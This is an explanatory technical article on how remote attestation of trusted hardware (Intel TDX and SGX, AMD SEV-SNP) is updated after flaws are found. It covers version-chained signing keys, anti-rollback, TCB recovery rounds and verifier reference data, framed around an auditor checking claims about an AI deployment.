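# Updating trusted hardware and its attestation after a flaw is found in deployed AI systems

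## What does attestation prove, and which parts of a chip can be changed later?

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of the hardware, firmware and software it is running. Cloud providers offer it together with trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Chipmakers have extended attestation to accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. The signed evidence, called an attestation report, can be trusted only while the components that produced it work as designed, and quite often they turn out to have flaws. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds of security fixes for the company's TEEs between February 2024 and February 2026.

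A hypothetical AI company rents a few thousand accelerators from a cloud provider and tells an outside auditor that it runs one particular model on them, always behind one particular safety filter. The auditor has never been inside the data centre and accepts the claim because every machine signs reports that match it. Then the processor maker announces a flaw, perhaps one like the out-of-bounds memory reads and writes that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026 in its TDX module, the software that manages confidential virtual machines (whole virtual machines that run inside a TEE). The machines have not changed and their signatures still verify, but the auditor can no longer conclude from them that the company's claim is true.

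### From challenge to decision

The usual names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The device under examination is the attester. The verifier checks the attester's reports against known good values, called reference values. The relying party, which is the auditor in the case above, acts on the verifier's result, for example by releasing a key or accepting a claim. The manufacturer vouches for the device's ability to sign securely and usually publishes the reference values.

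A typical exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use. The device has to include it in what it signs, so a report recorded last month fails the check.
2. The device measures its software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the input differs. Most of the measuring happens before the challenge arrives, while the machine boots or the virtual machine launches.
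3. The device puts the measurements, its firmware version numbers and the nonce into a report and signs it with its attestation key, a private key that it keeps for this purpose.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from that key up to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier compares the contents with the reference values. It need not insist on equality; a policy can accept any version at or above a minimum.
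6. The relying party decides what to do with the result.

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes, in slightly simplified form, how it measures a guest (the customer's virtual machine). The firmware loads the guest one memory page at a time, and after each page it replaces the running digest LD with Hash(LD || page || metadata), where || means joining end to end. A change to any page changes the final digest. Each attestation report also has 64 bytes that the guest can fill with any data. If the guest puts the hash of a public key there, the verifier can link later messages under that key to the virtual machine in the report.

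The auditor could have a verification service such as Intel's or Google's check the attestation. In a report on Intel TDX, Google accepts this but holds that customers must still decide for themselves whether to trust the result. This matters once a flaw is public, because a service can establish that a machine is missing patches, but only the relying party knows whether it can accept the risk.

According to Intel (2024), a successful attestation exchange for TDX proves which image was booted, which measurements were added while the guest ran, that the platform is genuine TDX, and that it is fully up to date. The last of these can become false without anyone touching the machine, because "up to date" is judged against a list that the manufacturer publishes and can change.

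Attestation also leaves much unproved. A matching hash identifies a program but does not show whether it has bugs. A fresh nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed measurements may be much older. Every device also has a lowest layer, the root of trust, which consists of the first code and secrets the chip relies on. The device produces no evidence about this layer, so the verifier can rely only on the manufacturer's claims about it.

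### The layers, from the circuits up

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. According to Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, the TCB includes the processor hardware, microcode, system firmware, BIOS settings and platform software. Microcode is updatable code that controls how a processor executes instructions, and the BIOS is the firmware that starts a server. Most of the TCB can be changed later. The exceptions Intel names are the circuitry and the cryptographic key fuses. A fuse is a bit that a manufacturer can set once and nobody can clear.

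AMD's arrangement is similar. A small, separate secure processor on the chip handles attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the secure processor's TCB on the Milan server generation as four layers: boot code in read-only memory, an off-chip bootloader, the SEV firmware, and the microcode of the main cores. Only the boot code is fixed at fabrication.

The table combines the two vendors' layers. A warm reset restarts the machine without cutting power; a cold reset cuts it.

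| Layer | Changeable after manufacture? | Who makes the change | Restart needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuitry | No, though microcode can work around many faults | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Fuses and root secrets | Existing secrets no; unused bits can be set once | Manufacturer at the factory; later changes depend on the design | Usually, since boot code reads the fuses at start-up |
| Boot code in read-only memory | No | Nobody | Does not apply |
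| Signed bootloader and early boot modules | Yes | Chipmaker signs, server maker packages it in a BIOS update, operator installs | Yes; a cold reset for Intel's authenticated code modules |
| Security firmware (AMD's SEV firmware) | Yes | AMD signs, operator installs | Not always; AMD has a live-update command |
| Microcode | Yes | Chipmaker issues it, operator loads it through the operating system or BIOS | Depends on the update; some take full effect only through the BIOS |
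| TEE software (Intel's TDX module and supporting enclaves) | Yes | Intel issues it, operator installs | Not if the hypervisor can swap the TDX module live; otherwise a warm reset. Enclaves only need reloading |
| Guest software | Yes | The customer who runs the guest | No machine restart; a new boot image needs a new guest launch |

(A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines on a server. An enclave is a TEE that protects a single application, as in Intel's SGX.)

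The AI company in the example controls only the bottom row. Every other repair depends on a chipmaker and the cloud provider, and often on a server maker too. Intel's guidance also has an entry for flaws with no planned mitigation, so a layer that someone could patch may remain unpatched.

Some changes involve no new code. Intel explains in its technical details on SGX attestation that a fully patched machine can still fail to get an "UpToDate" result because of its settings. Under several past advisories, leaving hyper-threading on, which lets one processor core run two instruction streams at once, is enough to produce "ConfigurationNeeded". The operator can turn it off in the BIOS, which reduces throughput somewhat.

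Fuses are only partly changeable after a chip ships. CHIPS Alliance publishes the fuse map for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into larger chips. The map lists a 512-bit seed for the device's secret, a hash that identifies the manufacturer's signing keys, masks for revoking those keys, and a 128-bit field for the firmware's security version number (SVN), a counter that developers raise only when an update fixes a security flaw. Nobody can replace the seed, but the revocation masks and the version field would be useless if nobody could set more of their bits after the chip shipped. Setting a separate bit turns off the version check.

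An AI server has more parts to check because it holds accelerators as well as a host processor. The draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), from the US standards agency NIST, lists graphics processors among the devices with highly privileged firmware. Such a server is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, whose trustworthiness depends on an appraisal of every part. A patched processor would therefore not satisfy the auditor if an accelerator in the same server were unpatched.

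### Why the first code cannot be replaced

A chip starts up in stages. In secure boot, one of two ways to use that sequence for security, each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip, works this way. According to its *Mask ROM Specification*, the boot code examines the next stage's anti-rollback parameters (which stop a device from returning to older, vulnerable firmware), verifies the signature, and shuts the boot down on failure.

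Measured boot leaves an outside verifier to decide whether to trust the software that was loaded. Each stage hashes the next, stores the result where the next stage cannot alter it, and hands over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, read-only code measures a bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, so the final evidence contains one set of statements about the bootloader and another about the kernel. A verifier who relies on the kernel's measurement therefore also relies on the bootloader that took it. A flaw in an early stage can make every later measurement unreliable, so the same programming error matters far more in a bootloader than in a guest virtual machine.

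Neither method works without a first stage that nothing has checked. If an update could replace all the code that verifies updates, an attacker who once got a false update accepted could install a verifier that approves anything, and the chip would have no sound code left to detect it. The code that checks the first update must therefore be code that no update can change. *Immutable Root of Trust (IRT)*, a reference page from the manufacturer Microchip, states that the first stage is inherently trusted and must have immutable firmware.

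The same property makes a bug in that stage permanent, so designers have good reason to keep it small. In *TEE*, a talk on SGX from inside Intel, Anati (2016) argued that a product is more robust when a larger share of its TCB can be upgraded. He said that hardware faults can't be repaired in the field, but microcode can work around many of them. Caliptra follows the same logic. Its fixed read-only stage starts a small piece of changeable code, which loads the main firmware. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed all three parts for Microsoft and reported that the developers had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October of that year. A review of the read-only part has to happen before fabrication for any flaws it finds to be fixed in that chip.

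Even a tiny first stage can still have flaws, because its unchangeable code must check a signature and usually handle secrets, and both are hard to implement without error.

### What a patch has to achieve

The auditor now hears that a fix is available. Installing it must remove the flaw, which would be enough for most purposes in ordinary computing. Here the operator must also prove to people who cannot see the machine that the flaw is gone, and old versions must not be able to pass as the new one. A fix can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

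New microcode can fix a flaw in an Intel processor before attestation shows the fix. An operator can load microcode at any time, and it starts correcting faults at once, except for updates that must go through the BIOS. Intel (2021), in a white paper on runtime updates, explains why SGX attestation still used to give the old version number until the machine restarted. The processor records its microcode version when software first uses SGX after a boot, and the attestation reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since. This caution makes sense because an enclave that started under faulty microcode may depend on keys or data created while the fault was open, and new microcode does not undo that. Intel added an instruction that refreshes the recorded version without a restart and generates fresh internal keys, but it works only after the operator has shut down every enclave and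 emptied the protected memory.

AMD addresses the same concern by adding information to the attestation report. Powell describes a field for the firmware versions at the guest's launch, alongside fields for the current versions, and leaves the relying party to decide whether it matters that the guest once ran on older firmware. It probably should matter to someone auditing a confidential virtual machine that has been running for months, through a live update.

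Some repairs do not appear in the vendor's attestation data. When a flaw requires changes to the enclave's own code, Intel returns the status "SWHardeningNeeded", but says its certification service supplies no data for judging whether a given enclave contains those changes. The relying party then has to recognise a corrected build from the enclave's measurement, so someone must already have examined that build.

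Keeping old firmware from passing as new is the hardest of these jobs, because the manufacturer signed the old firmware too, and a check that looks only at the signature will accept it. Anti-rollback mechanisms stop a device from running outdated firmware or from hiding that it does. AMD's platform keeps a "committed" version, which is the minimum it will accept, separate from the version now running. An operator can try new firmware while the minimum stays at the old level, then raise the minimum with a separate command. Until then the update is incomplete, because a machine running the fix can still return to the old firmware. Powell therefore calls the running version "informational" and advises relying parties to check the committed version for known vulnerabilities.

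A version number in a report is also only as reliable as the key that signed it. Shen and Qin recount that before SEV-SNP, each AMD chip signed with one fixed key, whatever firmware it was running. Anyone who obtained that key through a flaw in old firmware could sign a report naming any version, and later updates didn't help because the key stayed the same. With SEV-SNP, AMD tied the signing key to the firmware's version numbers to prevent old firmware from computing the keys of newer versions. Intel's SGX already derived keys from version numbers in this one-way manner when Anati described it in 2016.

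## How does a report prove which firmware version is running?

The simplest way to report a firmware version is to write the number into the report and sign the report with a key that never changes. AMD's first confidential virtual machines, SEV and SEV-ES, worked roughly like this. They relied on the secure processor to report its own version number (AMD, 2020, *AMD SEV-SNP*). A customer could set a minimum version, and the virtual machine would not load on anything older.

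The firmware under suspicion supplies the version number in the report. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) showed that on early SEV, anyone who extracted the key from old, flawed firmware could put any version number in a report, because firmware updates didn't change the key.

A stolen key can also be used away from the chip it came from. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes a scenario in which an attacker extracts the key from any SEV-capable processor and uses it to fake reports, even if the victim's virtual machine runs on a different processor. A cloud provider could use the key from one old chip to answer an auditor's challenges for a whole hall of machines, unless the auditor kept a list of the chips that should be there.

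### A separate secret for each version

SEV-SNP signs attestation reports with a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK) that is different for each chip and each set of firmware versions. Deriving this key requires a root secret R in the chip's fuses and a one-way hash function H. One-way means that H(x) is easy to compute from x, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from H(x).

Shen and Qin worked out the details by reverse engineering. The highest possible version number N gets the root secret itself, and each lower version gets the hash of the one above it:

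S(N) = R

S(v − 1) = H(S(v))

The secret for version v is therefore R hashed N − v times. N is 255 on AMD's Milan processors. A chain with only five versions, numbered 0 to 4, would fit in a small table.

| Firmware version | Its secret | Secrets this firmware can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | R | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | H(R) | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | H(H(R)) | 2, 1, 0 |
| 1 | H(H(H(R))) | 1, 0 |
| 0 | H(H(H(H(R)))) | 0 |

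Suppose the chip boots version 2 of its firmware. The boot code in read-only memory reads R from the fuses, hashes it twice to get the secret for version 2, erases the intermediate value and blocks further reads of R until the power is cut. Version 2 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 1, and twice more for version 0. To get the secret for version 3, it would have to invert the hash function H.

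Suppose someone then finds a flaw in version 2 and AMD releases version 3. At the next start, the boot code hashes R only once, so the new firmware gets H(R). An attacker who reinstalls version 2 and breaks it obtains the secrets for versions 2, 1 and 0, but a relying party that requires version 3 will reject anything signed with them. The chip doesn't need to be sent a new key, because it has been able to derive the version 3 key from its fuses since manufacture.

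The chain of secrets has to run from newer firmware versions to older ones. If each new secret were the hash of the previous one, the oldest firmware could compute the secrets for all later versions.

In the table, version 4's secret is the root secret R, because no hash separates the two. The same is true of version 255 on Milan. An extra hash at the top would hide R but gain little, because the top version's secret would still produce all the lower ones. Firmware that the boot code accepts as version 255 can therefore sign for any version.

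The boot code takes the version number from the firmware's header, so the scheme depends on the signature check that confirms the header came from AMD. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes a physical attack that defeated this check. The researchers could then give firmware any security version number, and they derived one Zen 3 EPYC processor's VCEKs for every possible combination of versions. Shen and Qin later extracted the root secret on Milan using only software.

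### Bootloader, firmware and microcode in one key

A real platform has several components with separate version numbers, and the signing key has to depend on all of them. Shen and Qin describe a chain for each layer, where the result of one chain becomes the starting point of the next. Write Hⁿ for n hashes in a row, and define

G(K, v) = H(zeros || H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(K))

where "zeros" is a fixed block of padding. If the bootloader has version b, the SEV firmware version f and the microcode version m, then:

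1. The boot code computes K₁ = G(R, b) and passes it to the bootloader.
2. The bootloader computes K₂ = G(K₁, f) and passes it to the SEV firmware.
3. The firmware computes K₃ = G(K₂, m), the seed for the signing key.

Changing any of the three numbers changes K₃ and therefore the signing key. The padding prevents one secret from having two uses. Without it, the value passed to the next layer would be H(S(v)), which is also the chain's secret for version v − 1. Each layer also passes on S(v − 1), which the next layer can use to compute the keys for all earlier versions.

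The algorithm does not protect the three version numbers equally. An attacker who controls firmware version 23 cannot produce a key for firmware version 24, but can produce one for any microcode version, because the firmware holds K₂, the top of the microcode chain. An attacker who controls the bootloader can choose both the firmware and microcode numbers. If a bootloader has a serious flaw, the auditor should therefore give no weight to those two numbers until the bootloader's number has gone up.

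AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines a 64-bit value, the TCB version, that combines the version numbers. On Milan and the next generation, Genoa, it has fields for the bootloader, the secure processor's operating system, the SNP firmware and the microcode. The Turin generation adds a fifth field. The microcode field holds the lowest patch level on any core, so a single core that missed an update lowers the value for the whole processor.

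### How the verifier recognises the key

The verifier needs none of these secrets. A report normally identifies the chip and the TCB version used to derive the signing key, and AMD's key distribution service supplies a certificate for that pair. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2023), the certificate contains the public key, a hardware identifier and a version number for each component. If the signature verifies, the signer had the secret for that version or a later one.

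The old fixed key has a smaller role in SEV-SNP processors. Shen and Qin note that the processors keep it for compatibility and that verifiers use its public half as the chip identifier when looking up the certificate.

AMD's service creates each certificate on request and does not store it. Customers can also request certificates for version numbers higher than any released firmware has, so that an urgent update need not wait for new certificates. However, the same specification lists an error for any number above a component's latest version, so it is unclear how far ahead a customer can go. To certify a public key that no chip has yet used, AMD must be able to compute the key itself, so it must keep each chip's root secret or something equivalent. A relying party therefore has to trust AMD to protect that data as well as to design the chip properly.

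Some cloud providers use a different signing key, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK), which AMD derives from a seed belonging to the provider. For a given TCB version, the service calculates the chained secret, encrypts it for one chip and sends it to the provider to load. The version protection is the same as with a VCEK, but the VLEK certificate identifies a provider and a version instead of a chip. As AMD describes the derivation, the chip's identity affects only the encryption for transport, so machines with the same provider seed and TCB version would share a signing key. If the key leaked from one machine, all of them would be in doubt until the version number rose.

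The operator can also switch off signing with a chip setting. The report then has zeros in place of a signature, and a careful verifier must not accept it as evidence.

### Four version numbers in one report

An SEV-SNP report contains four TCB versions because an update goes through several stages, and the guest may have been running during some of them. According to Powell, three of the versions should always satisfy reported ≤ committed ≤ current.

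| TCB value | What it records | Use to a relying party |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The versions now running | Background information, since the operator may still undo the latest update |
| Committed | The lowest versions to which the platform may return | Shows whether a version with a known flaw could come back |
| Reported | The versions from which the firmware derived the signing key | Identifies the certificate, and is the number the signature itself supports |
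| Launch | The versions running when the guest started or arrived from another machine | Shows whether the guest began on older firmware |

In an example from AMD's specification, a server boots with firmware 1.51.1 from its flash memory, and the hypervisor then loads 1.51.21 while the server runs. The current version is then 1.51.21, while the committed version is still 1.51.1. AMD calls the new firmware provisional at this stage. It works like committed firmware except that it never uses a signing key for a version above the committed one. The operator can go back to 1.51.1, but the firmware rejects every other image.

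When the operator issues the commit command, the committed version also becomes 1.51.21, and the operator can no longer return to earlier firmware. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that the command also raises the reported version to match. The operator can then install newer firmware, which is again provisional until committed.

Each firmware image specifies the oldest version that can be upgraded to it while SNP is running. An operator with an older version has to shut SNP down first, so if a provider skips updates for a year, the next one may interrupt its customers.

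An operator may have a good reason to report a lower firmware version for a while after an update. Raising the reported version changes the signing key, which then needs a new certificate. Verifiers that don't yet have that certificate will reject the machine's reports, even though the update made it safer. AMD lets the hypervisor install new firmware and keep signing with the older version's key until customers have fetched the new certificates. This works only because newer firmware can compute older secrets.

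Red Hat's bug ticket *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* describes a test server that reported an older firmware version than the one it was running. The platform had SNP firmware version 24 but reported 23, so a tool that compared the platform's TCB version with the reported one marked the result as a failure. The version numbers for the bootloader (4), the secure processor's operating system (0) and the microcode (213) matched. The kernel log shows that during start-up the server had replaced SEV firmware 1.55.17 with 1.55.29, which corresponds to version 24.

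The ticket gives no cause. Most likely nobody had committed the new firmware. In that case, AMD's rules require a reported version of 23 or lower, so the server was behaving correctly. An operator could also have set the lower number on purpose.

The ticket has a second mismatch, which the tool did not flag. It quotes an AMD bulletin for a December 2024 release that pairs firmware 1.55.29 with a Milan microcode revision ending in DB (219 in decimal). The server's microcode revision ended in D5 (213), which matches the value in the TCB version. Even after a commit, this machine would have only part of the listed update, and a relying party has to compare each component separately to notice.

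These figures also give a rough idea of how long the available version numbers will last. Under the 2023 certificate specification, AMD's service accepts values up to 127 for SNP firmware and up to 255 for microcode. After roughly four years on the market, Milan's SNP firmware had used 24, so plenty remained. Its microcode had reached 219, leaving only 36 higher values.

### Which of the four should the auditor check?

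Powell's advice to check the committed version works for many flaws, but it is weaker against a flaw that exposes signing secrets, because the signature proves only the reported version. The firmware that produced the report supplies the other three values.

The server in the Red Hat ticket would produce a report signed with the key for version 23, with a field listing version 24 as the running firmware. If version 23 had a flaw that gave an attacker control of the firmware, a machine still on version 23 could produce the same report, since it has the same signing key and the attacker could put any values in the fields. Early SEV had the same weakness, and it remains here for as long as relying parties accept the older key. An auditor worried about such a flaw should require a reported version of at least 24. The auditor then cannot confirm the fix during the provider's grace period for certificates.

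A high reported firmware version can still mislead an auditor if the virtual machine is running on a different platform from the one the auditor expects. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) modelled SEV-SNP's commands and messages mathematically and used an automated prover to check nearly a hundred properties. Many held, including the secrecy of critical keys. But messages between a virtual machine and the secure processor are not tied to a particular platform. They found that a cloud provider could exploit this to make a third party believe that a virtual machine was running on up-to-date firmware when it was not.

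The researchers worked from revision 1.55 of AMD's specification and did not try the attacks on real hardware, so the attacks show flaws in the written design. They propose a slight change that lets third parties detect when a guest has moved to a vulnerable platform. The flaws lie outside the version chain, which proves what firmware the signing machine could run. The auditor also needs to know that the guest is still on that machine.

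### Data that has to survive an update

Version-dependent keys are useful for sealing data as well as for signing. In sealing, a virtual machine encrypts data so that it can read the data again after a restart, on the same chip and under firmware it trusts. An update must not lock the virtual machine out of its own data, and old firmware with a known flaw must not be able to open data sealed after the fix.

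A version chain lets a guest keep access to old data after a firmware update while preventing older firmware from deriving newer keys. A guest under SEV-SNP can request a sealing key from the firmware tied to any TCB version up to the committed one. Suppose it sealed a database at version 23 and the operator has since committed version 24. The guest requests the version 23 key, decrypts the database and encrypts it again under the version 24 key. If the operator brings back version 23, that firmware cannot derive the newer key.

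The limit at the committed version keeps sealed data readable if the operator rolls back a provisional update. Without it, a guest could seal data to version 24 during a trial, and if the operator then returned to 23, the data would be unreadable until someone reinstalled 24.

Re-encrypting the database does not protect old copies, because an operator who saved one before the update can still attack version 23 and open that copy. If the database held passwords or the keys to a model's weights, the owner also has to replace those secrets, since a firmware update does not change them.

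Intel's SGX keys follow the same one-way rule. SGX also lets new firmware obtain older sealing keys, which Anati says is so that data can be migrated. The rule applies separately to the enclave's software and to the platform beneath it. A security fix to either one raises its version number and produces a new sealing key.

SGX attestation, as Anati described it in 2016, had an extra step because the version-dependent key, called the provisioning key, did not sign reports. An Intel enclave used it to certify the processor to an Intel server, and the machine then registered a fresh signing key there. After a firmware or microcode fix that raised the version number, the processor had a new provisioning key and had to contact the server again to register another signing key. Under this protocol, which is no longer used, Intel could decide after each such update whether to accept the machine.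 An AMD chip can sign with its new key without contacting anyone, and a provider can collect the certificate in advance.

### Keys derived from the code itself

A version number is a label that the manufacturer assigns. Two firmware builds with the same number get the same secret, even if their code differs. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) avoids the label and derives each key from a hash of the code that will use it. In simplified form, with F as a one-way function, each stage of the boot computes

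secret for the next stage = F(own secret, H(next stage's code))

and then starts the next stage with only the new secret. As in AMD's scheme, the root secret never leaves the first boot code. Any change to the next stage's code therefore changes every secret derived from it.

Shen and Qin suggest a derivation of this kind as one possible defence for future AMD chips. With a version chain, tampered firmware that passes the signature check with its version set to 255 receives the root secret. With DICE, it would receive a secret that matches no legitimate firmware, and its signatures would fail against the certificates for genuine versions, so a mistake in the signature check would be much less damaging.

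They also name two drawbacks, citing *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. New firmware could no longer compute the keys of older firmware, and AMD could no longer release several builds under one version number with a common key. The server in the Red Hat ticket went from build 17 to build 29 in one step. If AMD issued every build in between, DICE would need a new key for each one, even if it only improved performance, while a version chain would need a new key only when a fix raised the security version number. The manufacturer also cannot prepare certificates for code that nobody has written yet.

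Exact code hashes would also require the auditor to keep a current list of every acceptable build, and a machine running a good new build would fail the check until someone added its hash. With a version chain, the auditor can set a minimum version and accept anything from that version on.

DICE is most awkward to use with sealed data. An update changes the sealing key, so either the old firmware has to transfer the data before it stops running, or an outside party has to keep a recovery key. The old firmware can make the transfer in a planned update, but after a serious flaw is found, nobody wants to trust it to do so.

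A version chain also carries a risk, because any firmware with a valid signature and a high enough version number can open what earlier firmware sealed. If an attacker steals the manufacturer's signing key, or a government compels the manufacturer to sign a harmful update, that update can derive all the older sealing keys. Under DICE it could not, because its code would have a different hash. Which scheme is better seems to depend on whether the owner worries more about losing access to the data or about a malicious update.

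A system can use different methods for different keys. AMD leaves part of this choice to the guest when it requests a sealing key. The guest can mix in its launch measurement, which ties the key to one exact image, or its security version number, which lets later images open the data. For the safety filter in the auditor's example, the company might seal its logs with the version number so that an updated filter can still read them. It might tie a short-lived session key to the measurement, since no later image should need that key.

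Caliptra has the hardware to combine a DICE chain with a version chain, since its fuses hold both a secret seed, from which a DICE chain could start, and the firmware's security version number. A designer could derive the keys that sign reports from the seed and the code's hash, and the keys that seal data from a version chain. However, the fuse map doesn't show how the firmware derives its keys. The version number is useful even without a version chain, because the boot code can compare it with the number on new firmware and refuse anything older. This protects the chip, but a remote verifier can learn of the refusal only from a signed report.

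## How does a fix reach the machines and the people who check them?

A signed version number helps the auditor only if the auditor knows which number to require. That number changes whenever a serious flaw is found, so the chipmaker has to deliver a fix to the machines' operators and new reference values to everyone who checks the machines. Intel calls this process TCB recovery and numbers each round. Recovery 21, for flaws in the TDX module, began on 10 February 2026.

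### Where the flaws came from

Google, which rents out TDX virtual machines and so depends on Intel's module, found most of the flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's review of version 1.5, done with Intel's help in the second and third quarters of 2025. This version can move a running virtual machine from one server to another (live migration) and run virtual machines inside other virtual machines. It has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, all of which every TDX customer has to trust.

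The reviewers read through the module's interfaces, used Google's Gemini language model to help with the analysis, and tested their ideas on a TDX machine, which Google's reviewers of version 1.0 did not have. They also ran static analysis tools, which search source code for known kinds of mistakes, but these found little.

The review found five vulnerabilities. The worst let a compromised host turn on a virtual machine's debug mode during its transfer from another server. Debug mode gives the host full access to the virtual machine's memory, which TDX is meant to prevent. The module checked this setting during the transfer but not again at the end. Intel's fix stops a host from using the ordinary set-up path once a transfer has begun. The other four leaked the module's own memory. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its customers. The technology news site Neowin,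 in *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*, reports 35 further weaknesses and suggestions for improvement.

Google's review found most, but not all, of the flaws addressed in recovery 21. Intel's main advisory (2026) credits Google with five of its six flaws and an Intel employee with the sixth, which could only cause a denial of service. A separate advisory in the same recovery covers an out-of-bounds write in the module.

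Google's reviewers had no access to the source code of MCHECK, which comes with Intel's microcode patches and checks the platform's configuration. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a table of fixes by processor, lists MCHECK flaws in recoveries 19 and 20. So the review left out a part of the trusted computing base that had needed fixing twice in the previous year.

### One recovery, step by step

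Recovery 21 went roughly as follows.

1. Intel supplied corrected modules to its customers between September and December 2025, before it made the flaws public. Depending on the processor, the corrected version is 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14.
2. On 10 February 2026 Intel published the advisories. Server makers pass these on to their own customers. Supermicro's *Intel Platform Update (IPU) Update 2026.1 February 2026* (2026), for example, lists the out-of-bounds write as a flaw of medium severity.
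3. Each operator loads the new module. A loader, which is also part of the TCB, verifies the module before running it. The machine's new attestation reports then contain the module's higher security version number.
4. Intel issues new certificates for the platforms' signing keys, because these keys depend on version numbers. On servers with several processor packages, this step can go wrong. Intel warns in the documentation for its certification service that it may have no certificate for the new level if the operator has not sent an updated description of the platform.
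5. Intel publishes new reference data, a signed list of version combinations with a status for each.
6. The verifier downloads the list and compares the machine's report with it, and the relying party acts on the result.

An operator can install the fix well before the reference data changes. A cloud provider that loaded the corrected module in October 2025 protected its customers about four months before Intel's list required that version.

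The debug-mode flaw affected only virtual machines whose owners had allowed migration, a setting that appears in the attestation report. Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to confirm that migration was off until providers had fully deployed the fix. They also warned that a badly chosen migration policy could later let a virtual machine move from a patched server to a vulnerable one.

### How a verifier matches a machine against the list

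Intel's reference data for each type of platform lists TCB levels, newest first. Each level is a set of minimum version numbers. The verifier starts at the top and stops at the first level where the machine meets every minimum. That level determines the machine's status.

For SGX, each level has 16 component numbers and one more for the enclave that certifies the signing key. Three components are enough to show the method. The version numbers below are invented, but the levels correspond to the last three recoveries that affected Intel's 4th-generation Xeon processors.

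| TCB level | Microcode | BIOS security module | TDX module | Status in the newest list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery 21 | 5 | 3 | 7 | UpToDate |
| Recovery 20 | 5 | 3 | 6 | OutOfDate |
| Recovery 18 | 4 | 3 | 5 | OutOfDate |

A machine with versions 5, 3 and 7 matches the top level and is "UpToDate". A machine with 5, 3 and 6 has not received the new TDX module, so it matches the level for recovery 20 and is "OutOfDate".

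Suppose an operator installs the newest TDX module but has postponed the BIOS update from recovery 20. The machine's versions are then 4, 3 and 7. Its microcode is too old for recoveries 21 and 20, so it matches only recovery 18. A high version number in one component can't make up for a low one in another. If the BIOS security module were also at version 2, the machine would match no level, and the verifier would have to treat it as unsupported.

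According to Intel's *PCS V3 V4 migration guide*, the reference data lists TDX 1.5 modules separately from the other components, so the verifier must combine two results.

Intel defines six status labels for users of Trust Authority. "UpToDate" means the machine has the latest patches and no known advisory applies to it. A fully patched machine can still get "ConfigurationNeeded" if a setting must change, "SWHardeningNeeded" if software needs hardening, or "ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded" if both apply. "OutOfDate" means the machine lacks a patch, and "OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded" means it needs both a patch and a changed setting.

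The operator cannot always restore a good status by patching. When a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for flaws, and after the next recovery the processor can no longer get a positive result.

### Which fixes need a restart

Recovery 21 was fairly easy to install because it changed only the TDX module, which an operator with a suitable hypervisor can replace without a restart.

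Microcode fixes are less predictable. If the operating system or hypervisor can't make new microcode visible to attestation at run time, a warm reset is usually enough, as long as the microcode loads before the first enclave starts. But some microcode fixes show up in attestation only if they are delivered in a new BIOS, as are corrections to Intel's authenticated code modules.

The table below, derived from Intel's list, shows the most demanding fix each processor needed in each recovery. "Run time" means that an operator with suitable software could avoid a restart.

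| Server processor | 17 (Feb 2024) | 18 (Sept–Nov 2024) | 19 (May 2025) | 20 (Aug 2025) | 21 (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd-generation Xeon | Not affected | New BIOS | Run time | Not affected | Not affected |
| 4th-generation Xeon | New BIOS | New BIOS | Not affected | New BIOS | Run time |
| 5th-generation Xeon | Not affected | New BIOS | Not affected | New BIOS | Run time |
| Xeon 6 with P-cores | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | New BIOS | Run time |
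| Xeon 6 with E-cores | Not affected | Not affected | New BIOS | New BIOS | Run time |

No recovery affected all five processor families. A family needed a fix in 14 cases, nine of which required a new BIOS. The operator then has to wait for the server maker to test and release the BIOS, and move customers off each server before restarting it. With a few thousand machines, this could easily take weeks.

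### A year's delay by default

A verifier has to request reference data from Intel's certification service. If the request specifies "early", the service returns the data from the latest recovery, which is normally available from the day of disclosure. If it specifies "standard" or nothing, the service returns data that Intel first published about 12 months earlier. The default will switch to the recovery 21 data on 10 February 2027, 14 to 17 months after Intel supplied the corrected module to customers.

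Recoveries 17 to 21 span two years, an average of six months apart. With a 12-month delay, a verifier that uses the default is typically two recoveries behind. The gap was wider in early 2026 because recoveries 19, 20 and 21 all fell within nine months.

| Period | Newest recovery in the table above | Default reference data | Recoveries behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February to 12 May 2026 | 21 | 18 at most | At least 3 |
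| 13 May to 11 August 2026 | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| 12 August 2026 to 9 February 2027 | 21 | 20 | 1, or more after a further recovery |

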